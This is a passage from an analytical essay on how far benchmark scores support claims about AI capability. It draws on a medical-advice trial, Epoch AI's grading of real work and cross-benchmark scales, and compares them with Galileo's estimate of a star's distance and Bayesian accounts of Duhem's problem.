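A model's defenders could blame every failure on some extra demand of the task. Millière and Rathkopf accept this explanation only if the demand actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Experiments can test the first condition, but whether the second is met depends on what the claim is about. Much of the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi concerns this second condition.

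Writing a thousand moves without an error is an auxiliary demand, separate from the ability to work out how to solve the puzzle. But it is part of the ability to carry out an exact procedure unaided for a thousand steps, so a failure is good evidence that a model lacks that ability. Shojaee and colleagues had such evidence for the models they tested, but they went further than the Tower of Hanoi results allowed when they wrote of "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

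Inferring competence from success is the opposite mistake, because a student can cheat and a program can look up sums in a table. Lawsen came close to this mistake by treating a correct program for a famous puzzle as proof of "intact reasoning capabilities". A better test would use a new puzzle with a short method and a long solution, and ask for both the program and the list of moves.

Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimization problems. So whatever stopped the models of 2025 at eight disks was not a lasting barrier to difficult reasoning by AI. But the proof doesn't show that those models could reason well, that their failures at River Crossing were mere slips, or that a current model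 could write out all 8,191 moves for 13 disks without a mistake.

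## Medical advice and professional work: does a score carry over to use?

Even when a test is graded perfectly, a hospital or company that relies on the score must also assume that a model that does well on the test will do comparably well in the situation the test stands for. Medical exams stand for consultations, and sets of office tasks stand for jobs. Checking that assumption requires measuring how the model does in the consultation or job itself, or in something much closer to it than the original test.

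### A trial of medical advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, later published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmark scores carry over to use for medical advice. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in these situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a response on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

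| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, averaged | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with model users | better | about the same |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using a model. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

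The models did less well at choosing a course of action. Even without a patient involved, they were right only a little more than half the time, so a high score for medical knowledge would have been misleading about this ability.

### Where the loss arose

Results were lower when participants consulted the models than when the models worked alone, for two reasons. The models received only what the participants typed instead of the complete scenario, and the participants gave the final answer instead of the models.

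In a sample of 30 conversations, the researchers found that 16 participants gave only part of the relevant information in their first message. Across the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, compared with 95% when given the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases, so they left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. A model typically offered two or more possible conditions, most of them wrong, and participants had little basis for choosing between them.

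Small differences in wording could also change the model's response. Two participants described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The objection that the users failed here, rather than the models, is a fair defence of the claim that a model can identify which conditions fit a written description. It doesn't support the claim that the model can advise patients, because that includes asking about what they left out and making the important point clear. A doctor who diagnosed well from notes but couldn't get a history from a patient would have the same problem.

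The trial also assumes that its results carry over to real patients, although its participants were acting. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a few written lines can convey and has more reason to ask again, but may also be frightened or confused. The models in the trial are also old. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the original GPT-4o scores about 129, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A current model may be much better at asking questions, but a higher index score does not show that it is.

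### Trained users and simulated patients

A randomized trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, had the opposite result. Students with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were.

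This doesn't contradict the trial with the public, because the users and their task were different. Medical students working through prepared cases can judge which details matter and which suggestions are plausible. Results have also varied in trials with clinicians, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes as limited and mixed the evidence that models improve clinicians' diagnoses in realistic settings.

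Developers often want a cheaper test than a trial, so they have a second model play the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. Simulated patients read the scenario carefully and report it in complete sentences, and they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. The simulated results were a poor predictor of where people would fail.

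*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that guides patients through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In simulated conversations, the right flowchart was among the system's top three choices 95.29% of the time, and the system followed the charts with 99.10% accuracy. The second figure is precise because it comes from 37,200 tests, but more simulated conversations would not show how often real patients give answers that fit the chart.

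Models do not always do well in simulations. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 models with clinicians in simulated psychiatric encounters. On five objective measures of competence, medical trainees beat the strongest specialized medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and experts beat it by 37. The best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), though clinicians may have been less warm towards a simulated patient than towards a real one.

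A test can also exaggerate failure. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues this about consumer health systems, and Millière and Rathkopf raised the same concern about failures in general. A test score can therefore overstate or understate how well a system works in use.

### One scale for many benchmarks

There is also evidence that scores do predict performance on other tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the equation

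score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

Here *C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is how steeply scores on benchmark *b* rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because different models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare two models that never took the same benchmark.

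The researchers then checked the scale against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Eighteen individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

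This result supports carry-over from one set of tests to another. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so it doesn't show how the scale relates to a patient's conversation or a firm's output. The study also covers models of very different strength, and it is easier to predict that a new model will beat one from years before than to choose between two current rivals. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. By the fitted line, that gap corresponds to about a twofold difference in time horizon, which could easily matter to a buyer but is hard to tell apart from error.

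Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture a model's capabilities, and that they use one for simplicity. Their scale underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the use of images, while Gemini models did better. Lee gives a newer example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version of the index for software engineering.

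### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI also compared its index with its staff's actual work. Its researcher Anson Ho began in February 2026 by trying to automate his own job, in what he called a subjective evaluation, and the models failed all of his tasks.

The October round was larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

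Epoch evaluated the models' output against a rubric of what it would require from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items on average. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if the output met 100% of them, so the paper counts 65% as a failure.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on the index.

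The index could have missed this difference because it combines many benchmarks, most of which have answers that a program can check. In October, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Critics accused Apple's researchers of making a very similar mistake with the Tower of Hanoi.

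### What the hand grading assumes

The 17-point gap is a measurement too, and it depends on premises about the graders, the rubric and the tasks.

The October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for an average gap of 17 points would run from about zero to 34. With a single attempt at each task, part of the gap could also be luck.

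Epoch's staff chose the tasks, set the standard and judged the results. They know what good work at Epoch looks like, which is an advantage over an outside grader. But graders may disagree with one another, or expect more of a model than of a colleague. When METR asked maintainers to review code that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68% of it. Epoch could run a similar check by having graders score finished work by employees and models without knowing who had produced it. If the employees averaged 90%, a model's 82% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%.

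Handing the grading to a model wouldn't remove this problem, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

The percentage also depends on how the rubric divides a task. Hong and colleagues warn that a model may have met mainly the easier items, so 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. As with the Tower of Hanoi, partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring support different claims about the same work. If the score were the share of tasks completed to the employee standard, both models would get zero in November and there would be no gap between them.

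The choice of tasks also makes models more likely to fail every task. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense for finding out what models still can't do. But if evaluators drop each task once a model masters it, "no model met the standard on any task" will stay true for longer than it would with a fixed sample of Epoch's work.

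### Other measures of professional work

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank the same two models in the opposite order. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. The researchers chose fields where they expect frontier models to have the most impact and left out others such as government and real estate. Both rankings may be accurate for the work they cover. A law firm has no obvious reason to prefer Epoch's ranking, and a small research institute may have little use for a score that includes chip design.

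The Remote Labor Index tests models on freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis. Human judges compare each result with one by a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the model did at least as well. Some of the models in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also have scores on Epoch's index:

| Model | Epoch index (90% interval) | Freelance projects done at least as well as the professional |
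|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 8.3% |

Fable 5 had the highest index score and also completed the most projects. The other two models are in reverse order, but their intervals on the index overlap so much that this means little. A reader could not have predicted from the index scores that Fable 5 would complete about twice as many projects as either rival, or that it would still fall short on more than four-fifths of them. When the project benchmark was released, the best agent completed only 2.5%, so the rate has risen quickly.

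### Do economic benchmarks add anything?

Benchmarks made from professional work might measure something about that work that general scores leave out. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a public leaderboard captured in July 2026. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid work or the use of software tools over many steps. Complete scores existed for 96 configurations, some of which were the same model at different reasoning effort settings.

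In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks rise and fall together in a way that the other eight do not share, and found that they don't. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain many scores, found one dominant trait. The models' release dates statistically accounted for about half of the variation in that trait. Even after Zhu adjusted for the dates, the economic benchmarks formed no group of their own.

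In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once with a single general trait and once with three. Using three traits reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores rescaled to a variance of 1. So a model's profile contains some information that a single number loses, but the improvement is small. It also reversed when Zhu replaced the linear prediction methods, which fitted best, with methods based on decision trees.

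The two tests disagree less than they seem to. The three traits also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. This suggests that buyers should look at several scores instead of one, but shouldn't assume that a column labelled "professional tasks" measures a separate ability. This fits what Desai and colleagues found for reasoning and knowledge.

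Neither test measures anything beyond benchmark scores. Zhu explicitly excludes external economic impact from the study, and predicting a score on an economic benchmark is not the same as predicting whether a firm that buys the model will get more done.

### Carry-over that is still assumed

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. Their evidence against the intelligence tests is thin, mostly two charts in which models that do well on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI do not reliably do well in human preference votes or on practical tasks. They define generality as a model's average performance over an environment of tasks:

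*E*(*M*) = average of *f*(*M*, *t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*M*, *t*) is how well model *M* does on task *t*, and *Q* specifies how often each kind of task occurs. Using this average avoids assuming that one hidden trait explains all the scores. But someone still has to choose *Q*, and if it doesn't match the tasks people will give the model, the average won't carry over to use either.

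The available tests are far from a representative *Q* for the economy as a whole. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to a standard list of American occupations. The benchmarks covered 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5% of tasks). Computing and mathematics had the best coverage, with 29 of 36 occupations, while only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations had any. Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps, and it counted only public agent benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so the coverage of all tests is higher.

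Researchers have most thoroughly tested whether scores on one benchmark predict scores on others, and they often do, especially when the models differ greatly in strength. In tests on freelance projects and at one research institute, scores roughly predicted how models would rank on professional work, but poorly predicted how much of that work would be acceptable. In the trial where members of the public asked 2024 models about their symptoms, the models' benchmark scores did not carry over to use, and it remains an assumption that current models' scores do.

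There is even less evidence that benchmark scores carry over to lasting results. The medical trial recorded what people said they would do but didn't track whether they recovered. Epoch judged finished tasks but didn't measure whether the institute produced better research over a year. Someone who cites a benchmark score as evidence that a model will improve a nation's health or double a company's output is also assuming that stated intentions lead to recovery and that finished tasks lead to better work over time.

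## Whether the two kinds of inference have the same structure

Galileo inferred a star's distance from the width of its disk and premises about the star. People likewise infer an AI system's ability from a benchmark score and premises about the tasks, the grader and the users. In both cases, the same observation can lead to a different conclusion if a premise changes.

| Case | Observation | Premise | Stated as an assumption? | Test of the premise | Direction of the error |
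|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar's distance | A disk 6 arcseconds wide | The star is as large as the sun | Yes | Parallax, brightness and spectra | Distance 2 to 3 times too small |
| Mizar's distance | The same disk | The disk is the star's body | No | Stars vanishing behind the moon, Herschel's silver globules | Distance about 7,000 times too small |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% of tasks passed | The tests accept all correct patches and no others | Usually not | Engineers' audit, maintainers' reviews | Too low where tests reject correct patches, too high where they accept wrong ones |
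| Tower of Hanoi | Few or no correct solutions beyond eight disks | A wrong list of moves shows a limit of reasoning | No | Single moves with error correction, shorter lists from the same puzzle | Ability too low |
| Medical advice | Models alone name a relevant condition 94.9% of the time | People who consult the models do about as well | Usually not | Trial with 1,298 people | Too high |
| Professional work | Two models roughly tied on a general index | Models with equal scores do equally good work | Usually not | Epoch AI's grading of its own tasks by hand | Gap between the models too small |

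Both of Galileo's errors made him underestimate Mizar's distance, so he could have kept 300 AU as a minimum distance for any star at least as large as the sun. In SWE-bench's tests, some errors raise scores and others lower them, so 80.9% is neither a minimum nor a maximum until someone has measured both kinds.

### Where the premise decided the conclusion

If Galileo had assumed the true width of Mizar's brighter stars, about 2.4 suns, he would have calculated a distance of 720 AU instead of 300, which changes only the figure. But his contemporaries had no way to know that the true width was so close to the sun's. Some thought that, if Copernicus was right, every visible star had to be wider than the earth's orbit, or at least 215 times as wide as the sun. That would put Mizar more than 64,000 AU away. Galileo's premise about size turned out to be nearly right, but his result depended on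 choosing it over the rivals that astronomers took seriously.

Whether Mizar counted against the earth's motion depended on the assumption that the stars are suns of about the same size. *Regarding the Potential Impact of Double Star Observations* points out that two stars of unequal size could be neighbours. Galileo's rule gives no distance without the further premise that the disk seen through the telescope is the star's true disk.

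For SWE-bench Verified, replacing the premise puts the share of tasks the best model truly solved as high as 97% or as low as 40%, depending on which of the published faults in the tests one corrects for. The claim that the model can repair many reported bugs holds in either case, but the claim that it fails on a fifth of them doesn't.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the rival premise is that the models knew the method but slipped while writing out a long list of moves. This premise undermines the conclusion that they had reached a limit of reasoning, but not the conclusion that they could not reliably write out 255 correct moves unaided. Rare slips explain the failures at River Crossing poorly, so the conclusion about reasoning is harder to challenge there.

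The premise about users was decisive for any health service that wanted to offer the models to the public, because the success rate fell so far when people used them. A researcher who claimed only that the models recognize conditions from a full written description didn't need that premise. Similarly, the tie on Epoch's index mattered to a buyer choosing between the two models, but not to someone asking whether either could take over a job at Epoch, since neither met the standard on any task.

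### How doubt about a premise spreads to the conclusion

Probabilities show how much a decisive premise matters. Let *C* be the conclusion and *B* the premise, and take the observation as given. Then:

P(*C*) = P(*B*) × P(*C* | *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*C* | not *B*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the conclusion has a 95% chance of being true if the premise holds and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Two people have seen the same data and disagree only about the premise. The one who is 90% confident in the premise should give the conclusion a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. The one who is 40% confident should give it 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 50%.

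With these figures the formula simplifies to P(*C*) = 0.20 + 0.75 × P(*B*). The 0.75 is the gap between 95% and 20%, and it measures how decisive the premise is. For an idle premise the gap is zero, so doubt about the premise doesn't affect the conclusion.

Better data of the same kind helps little. Suppose an evaluator runs the model so many times that the conclusion becomes certain if the premise holds. The person with 40% confidence in the premise would move only from 50% to 52% confidence in the conclusion. If checking the grader instead raised their confidence in the premise to 90%, their confidence in the conclusion would rise from 50% to 87.5%.

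Small doubts also add up. An inference from a score to an ability needs at least five premises. If each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If the conclusion is certain when all five are true and has a 20% chance of being true otherwise, its overall probability is about 67%. This estimate is too low when a false premise barely weakens the conclusion, and errors in opposite directions may cancel.

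### Who takes the blame for a failed prediction

The calculation so far concerns a conclusion that fits the data. When a prediction fails, Duhem's problem is to decide whether the theory or a background premise is at fault. Bayesian philosophers treat this as a question about degrees of belief, which a reasoner should revise by the rules of probability.

*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) returns to an example Dorling had analysed three years earlier. Astronomers had found that the moon was slowly speeding up in its orbit. Laplace seemed to have derived the effect from Newton's theory, but Adams found a mistake in his mathematics, and the theory no longer gave the right figure. The calculation also assumed that tidal friction and other effects were not noticeably changing the earth's rotation. Scientists kept Newton's theory and gave up that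 assumption.

Dorling supposes that a typical scientist gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6. He calculates that after the failure the theory should fall to 0.897 and the assumption to 0.003. The theory's probability barely falls because most of its rivals couldn't explain the moon's motion either. Dorling assigns only 2% of the rivals' probability to theories that could explain it without tides or some similar influence.

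He then makes the theory less probable than the assumption, at 0.6 against 0.9. The theory falls only to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.067, so most of the blame still falls on the initially more probable statement. On his account, how well the rivals explain the result matters most.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that this reconstructs a decision without justifying it. A scientist with the same degrees of belief, but with theory and assumption exchanged, would reach the opposite verdict. Dorling's second example shows that exchanging the two starting probabilities isn't enough. The scientist would also have to exchange the beliefs about what each rival predicts. But Mayo is right that the calculation cannot show that any of these beliefs are warranted.

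Her objection has more force for Mizar. There, Copernicus's theory had a serious rival that fitted the result perfectly, because Brahe expected no parallax at all. Michael Strevens, another Bayesian, isolated the effect of learning just one thing, that a theory and an auxiliary assumption are not both true. If *T* is the theory, *A* is the assumption and the two are independent, the theory's new probability is:

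P′(*T*) = P(*T*) × (1 − P(*A*)) / (1 − P(*T*) × P(*A*))

Let *T* be the earth's motion and *A* Galileo's account of Mizar, with real disks and two sun-sized stars. Suppose that together they rule out the unchanging separation of the stars, and that giving up either one makes it unsurprising. Three astronomers who all start with 60% confidence in *A* then end up far apart:

| Astronomer | Earth moves, before | Earth moves, after | Galileo's account of Mizar, after |
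|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced Copernican | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| Undecided | 50% | 29% | 43% |
| Follower of Brahe | 10% | 4% | 57% |

The Copernican concludes that the premise about the stars is wrong, while the undecided astronomer has more reason to doubt the earth's motion. Each reasons correctly from their prior beliefs, and looking at Mizar again would not resolve their disagreement.

Mayo proposes instead to test the auxiliary assumption severely, with a test it would probably fail if it were false. Until the assumption has passed such a test, a failed prediction doesn't discredit the theory. Nor does it show that the assumption is false, which takes separate evidence. Galileo's observation of Sirius from darkness to sunrise was not a severe test, because a false disk would have passed it. Watching the moon cover a star was a severe test, because a real disk would have disappeared gradually.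 Copernicans and followers of Brahe could both accept that test, since it didn't depend on whether the earth moved.

The same distinction applies to Claude Opus 4.5's 42% score on CORE-Bench. Nobody could rule out a fault in the grader before it was examined, but a researcher then found positive evidence of one: it had penalized a rounded answer. Mayo's approach gives little guidance to someone who has to act before a severe test exists, and the probabilities are still useful in that situation.

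Sometimes there is no need to settle the auxiliary assumption. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, imagines a man who tests positive for tuberculosis with one of two kits. The first gives a positive result for 997 of 1,000 people who have the disease and 2 of 1,000 who don't. The figures for the second are 990 and 5. A positive result is about 500 times as probable with the disease as without it on the first kit, and 198 times on the second. The result is therefore strong evidence of tuberculosis whichever kit the doctor used, though it provides almost no evidence about which kit that was.

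By the same replacement test, the choice of kit does not affect the conclusion. The choice would be decisive if one possible kit gave everybody a positive result. A benchmark grader that accepts every correct patch and 40% of wrong ones is closer to that case, because a correct patch is only 2.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

### A star's distance and a model's ability

The two kinds of inference have the same logical structure, but they differ in what the conclusion is about and in how long a test of a premise stays useful.

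An AI system's capability depends partly on what people decide to count as capability, whereas a star's distance doesn't depend on what anyone means by "distant". Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers keep revising the meanings of "intelligence" and "understanding" as new AI systems appear, so these terms don't work as "mass" and "charge" do in physics. Some researchers described GPT-4 as an early form of general intelligence, while Yann LeCun said that AI systems were not as smart as a cat. Nguyen attributes such disagreements largely to people having different aspects of intelligence in mind.

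Measurement can therefore settle a dispute about how far away a star is, but not one about what counts as a capability. After Bessel's measurement, anyone who still put 61 Cygni at a few hundred AU was wrong. Two people can accept every number in the trial of medical advice and still disagree about whether the models "can give medical advice", if only one of them thinks this includes asking patients about what they left out. This is why Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state their assumptions about capability. The difference is one of degree, because "the stars are suns" also had several meanings, and some benchmark claims, such as "a maintainer would merge this patch", are fairly definite.

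Astronomers could also rely on laws that hold far from where people discovered them. Sodium produces the same spectral lines in a laboratory flame and in the light of Aldebaran. Nguyen notes that research on deep learning has produced few regularities that hold so broadly. Nobody has a law for predicting a model's performance in a hospital from its exam score, so someone has to run the trial in the hospital.

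Measuring a star does not change it, but developers train models to do well on benchmarks. A test that separated good programmers from bad ones one year may only separate those who trained for it from those who didn't the next. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Kalaitzidis argues that in AI, researchers may also gradually redefine the ability itself as whatever the benchmark can detect, whereas Goodhart's law assumes a fixed target that the measure stops tracking. This can happen even if no model has seen the test questions, so removing contamination would not prevent it.

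Kalaitzidis supports this mainly with a close reading of one proposal for machines that learn on their own, which is thin evidence about a whole field. The history of SWE-bench suggests that the redefinition is at least incomplete. Engineers still had an idea of good code that didn't come from the benchmark's tests, so they could see that the tests rejected good code. Either way, a premise about a benchmark can become false because people have started to rely on it, a problem astronomers never had with Mizar.

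The tests also take very different amounts of time. More than two centuries passed between Galileo's notes on Mizar and Bessel's parallax, because astronomers needed better instruments and new physics. An engineer can read a benchmark's tests this week. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation only five months after making it. Evaluators therefore have less excuse for not checking their premises than Galileo had for not checking the size of the stars, although he could have tested the disks himself. Some premises about AI are also slow to test, and engineers can't change that. A study of whether patients recover, for example, has to last long enough for them to recover.

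Mizar's distance remained valid once astronomers had measured it, but a new AI model can make an old check of a premise obsolete within months. Newer models have already surpassed those in the medical trial and in METR's study of maintainers. How long a check stays valid depends on what it examined. A SWE-bench test that requires a function named `get_annotation` is faulty whichever model takes it, so that finding still applies to newer models. The share of passing patches that maintainers would reject depends partly on the models that wrote them, so researchers have to measure it again for newer models.

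### Does every inference have this problem?

Every inference, in astronomy as elsewhere, relies on background premises, so a capability claim based on a benchmark isn't flawed merely because it relies on some. The complaint applies only to the few premises that could change the conclusion, which the replacement test identifies.

Elliott Sober's work suggests a standard for those few. He criticized the argument that living things show the work of an intelligent designer. To predict what a designer would make, one has to assume something about the designer's goals and abilities. Sober holds that there must be grounds for these assumptions that don't depend on the hypothesis under test, on its rival, or on the observation one wants to explain, so one can't choose them just because they give the right prediction.

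Boudry and Leuridan reply in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022, in circulation by 2011) that this restriction is too severe and would rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. They think the design argument fails instead because it conflicts with the evidence. Lutz defends Sober in *Auxiliary Assumptions, Unification, and Intelligent Design* (2011), arguing that Boudry and Leuridan's counterexamples rest on a misunderstanding of Sober's criterion and that their looser version of it is trivial. But in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I* (2011), Lutz also finds Sober's restrictions partly redundant, partly unjustified and, above all, too weak.

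The discovery of Neptune shows why the demand can seem too strong. Adams and Leverrier assumed an eighth planet based on Newton's mechanics and Uranus's departures from its predicted orbit, the observations they wanted to explain. A rule against assuming anything without independent support would have stopped them from working out where to look. Sober's demand seems to me too strong for a hypothesis proposed for testing, but about right for a claim others are meant to rely on. Until an observer found Neptune, the calculation gave astronomers a reason to look for it, but would have been weak grounds for declaring Newton's mechanics confirmed.

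This is a modest standard for benchmarks. A developer may assume that a grader works while trying it out. But before a hospital buys the model, someone should check the grader without using the model's high score as evidence that the grader is sound.

### Did Galileo's boldness pay?

Another objection is that Galileo was right that the stars are suns, and a more cautious astronomer would have missed it. On this view, a science sometimes needs a bold premise that nobody can yet test.

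Galileo was right about what the stars are, but his evidence didn't show it. The Jesuit astronomer André Tacquet, who died in 1660, used telescopic measurements to calculate that if the earth moves, Sirius must be at least nine times as wide as the earth's orbit, and even little Alcor must be twice as wide as the orbit. He wrote that Galileo had tried "in vain" to escape this result. Graney concludes that the idea of a universe of distant suns had no scientific support until after Tacquet's death. That roughly fits the dates of the first published tests of the stars' telescopic disks, Huygens's in 1659 and Horrocks's in 1662.

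In the probability calculation, the 20% represents cases like this one, where the conclusion is true even though a premise behind it is false. Even in these cases, the numbers are rarely right. Galileo's distance for Mizar was too small by a factor of nearly 17,000, and anyone who had used it to plan a search for parallax would have expected to find it within weeks.

Bold premises that failed are also easy to forget. Kepler was at least as bold as Galileo when he claimed that the stars were giant, and so were the astronomers who predicted the planet Vulcan.

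The better argument for boldness is that an untested premise can suggest a test. Galileo's supposition that stars lie at different distances led to the double-star test in the *Dialogue*, and Bessel later used a similar method. But to propose the test, Galileo only had to consider the premise worth testing, and reporting 2,160 AU as the distance of a star didn't help him do that.

### Would more benchmarks help?

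The last objection is that although each benchmark has faults, they should average out over many benchmarks. This works when the faults are independent. If twelve tests have errors of the same typical size and nothing in common, the error of their average is about 29% as large as that of a single test. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is about 60% as large. Adding more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below about 55%, because the shared part of the error does not shrink.

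Nobody knows how strongly the errors of AI benchmarks are correlated, because measuring that would require knowing the models' true abilities. Researchers can measure the correlation between scores. Zhu found that every pair among the twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. One would expect this result if all twelve were sound measures of a single ability, but also if they shared a fault that favours the same models.

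They do share some premises. One organisation ran all twelve with the same software. This makes the scores easier to compare, but a mistake in the setup could affect every column. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their combined scale inherits many of the limitations of the benchmarks it combines. For instance, the prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets used in tests often differ from those in the products people use. Adding more benchmarks that differ from the products in the same way would not show how that difference affects the scores.

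The assumption that benchmarks are uncontaminated may be the most troublesome shared premise, because contamination doesn't affect all models equally. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes an audit that deletes, rewrites or adds noise to the information in benchmark questions and checks which models then show suspicious gains. Such gains were widespread, but their size varied between models, so two models with similar scores may not deserve the same confidence. If a developer's training data contains material from many public benchmarks, averaging its model's scores over those benchmarks doesn't remove the advantage.

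Galileo, Marius, Flamsteed and Cassini all measured star disks, but the disks were false, so averaging their figures would not have removed the error. The moon test was informative because it could go wrong only in other ways, such as through a mistake about how fast the moon moves. Review by maintainers has the same advantage for a programming benchmark. Their judgments have their own faults, but a patch can't pass their review merely because an automated test omitted a check.
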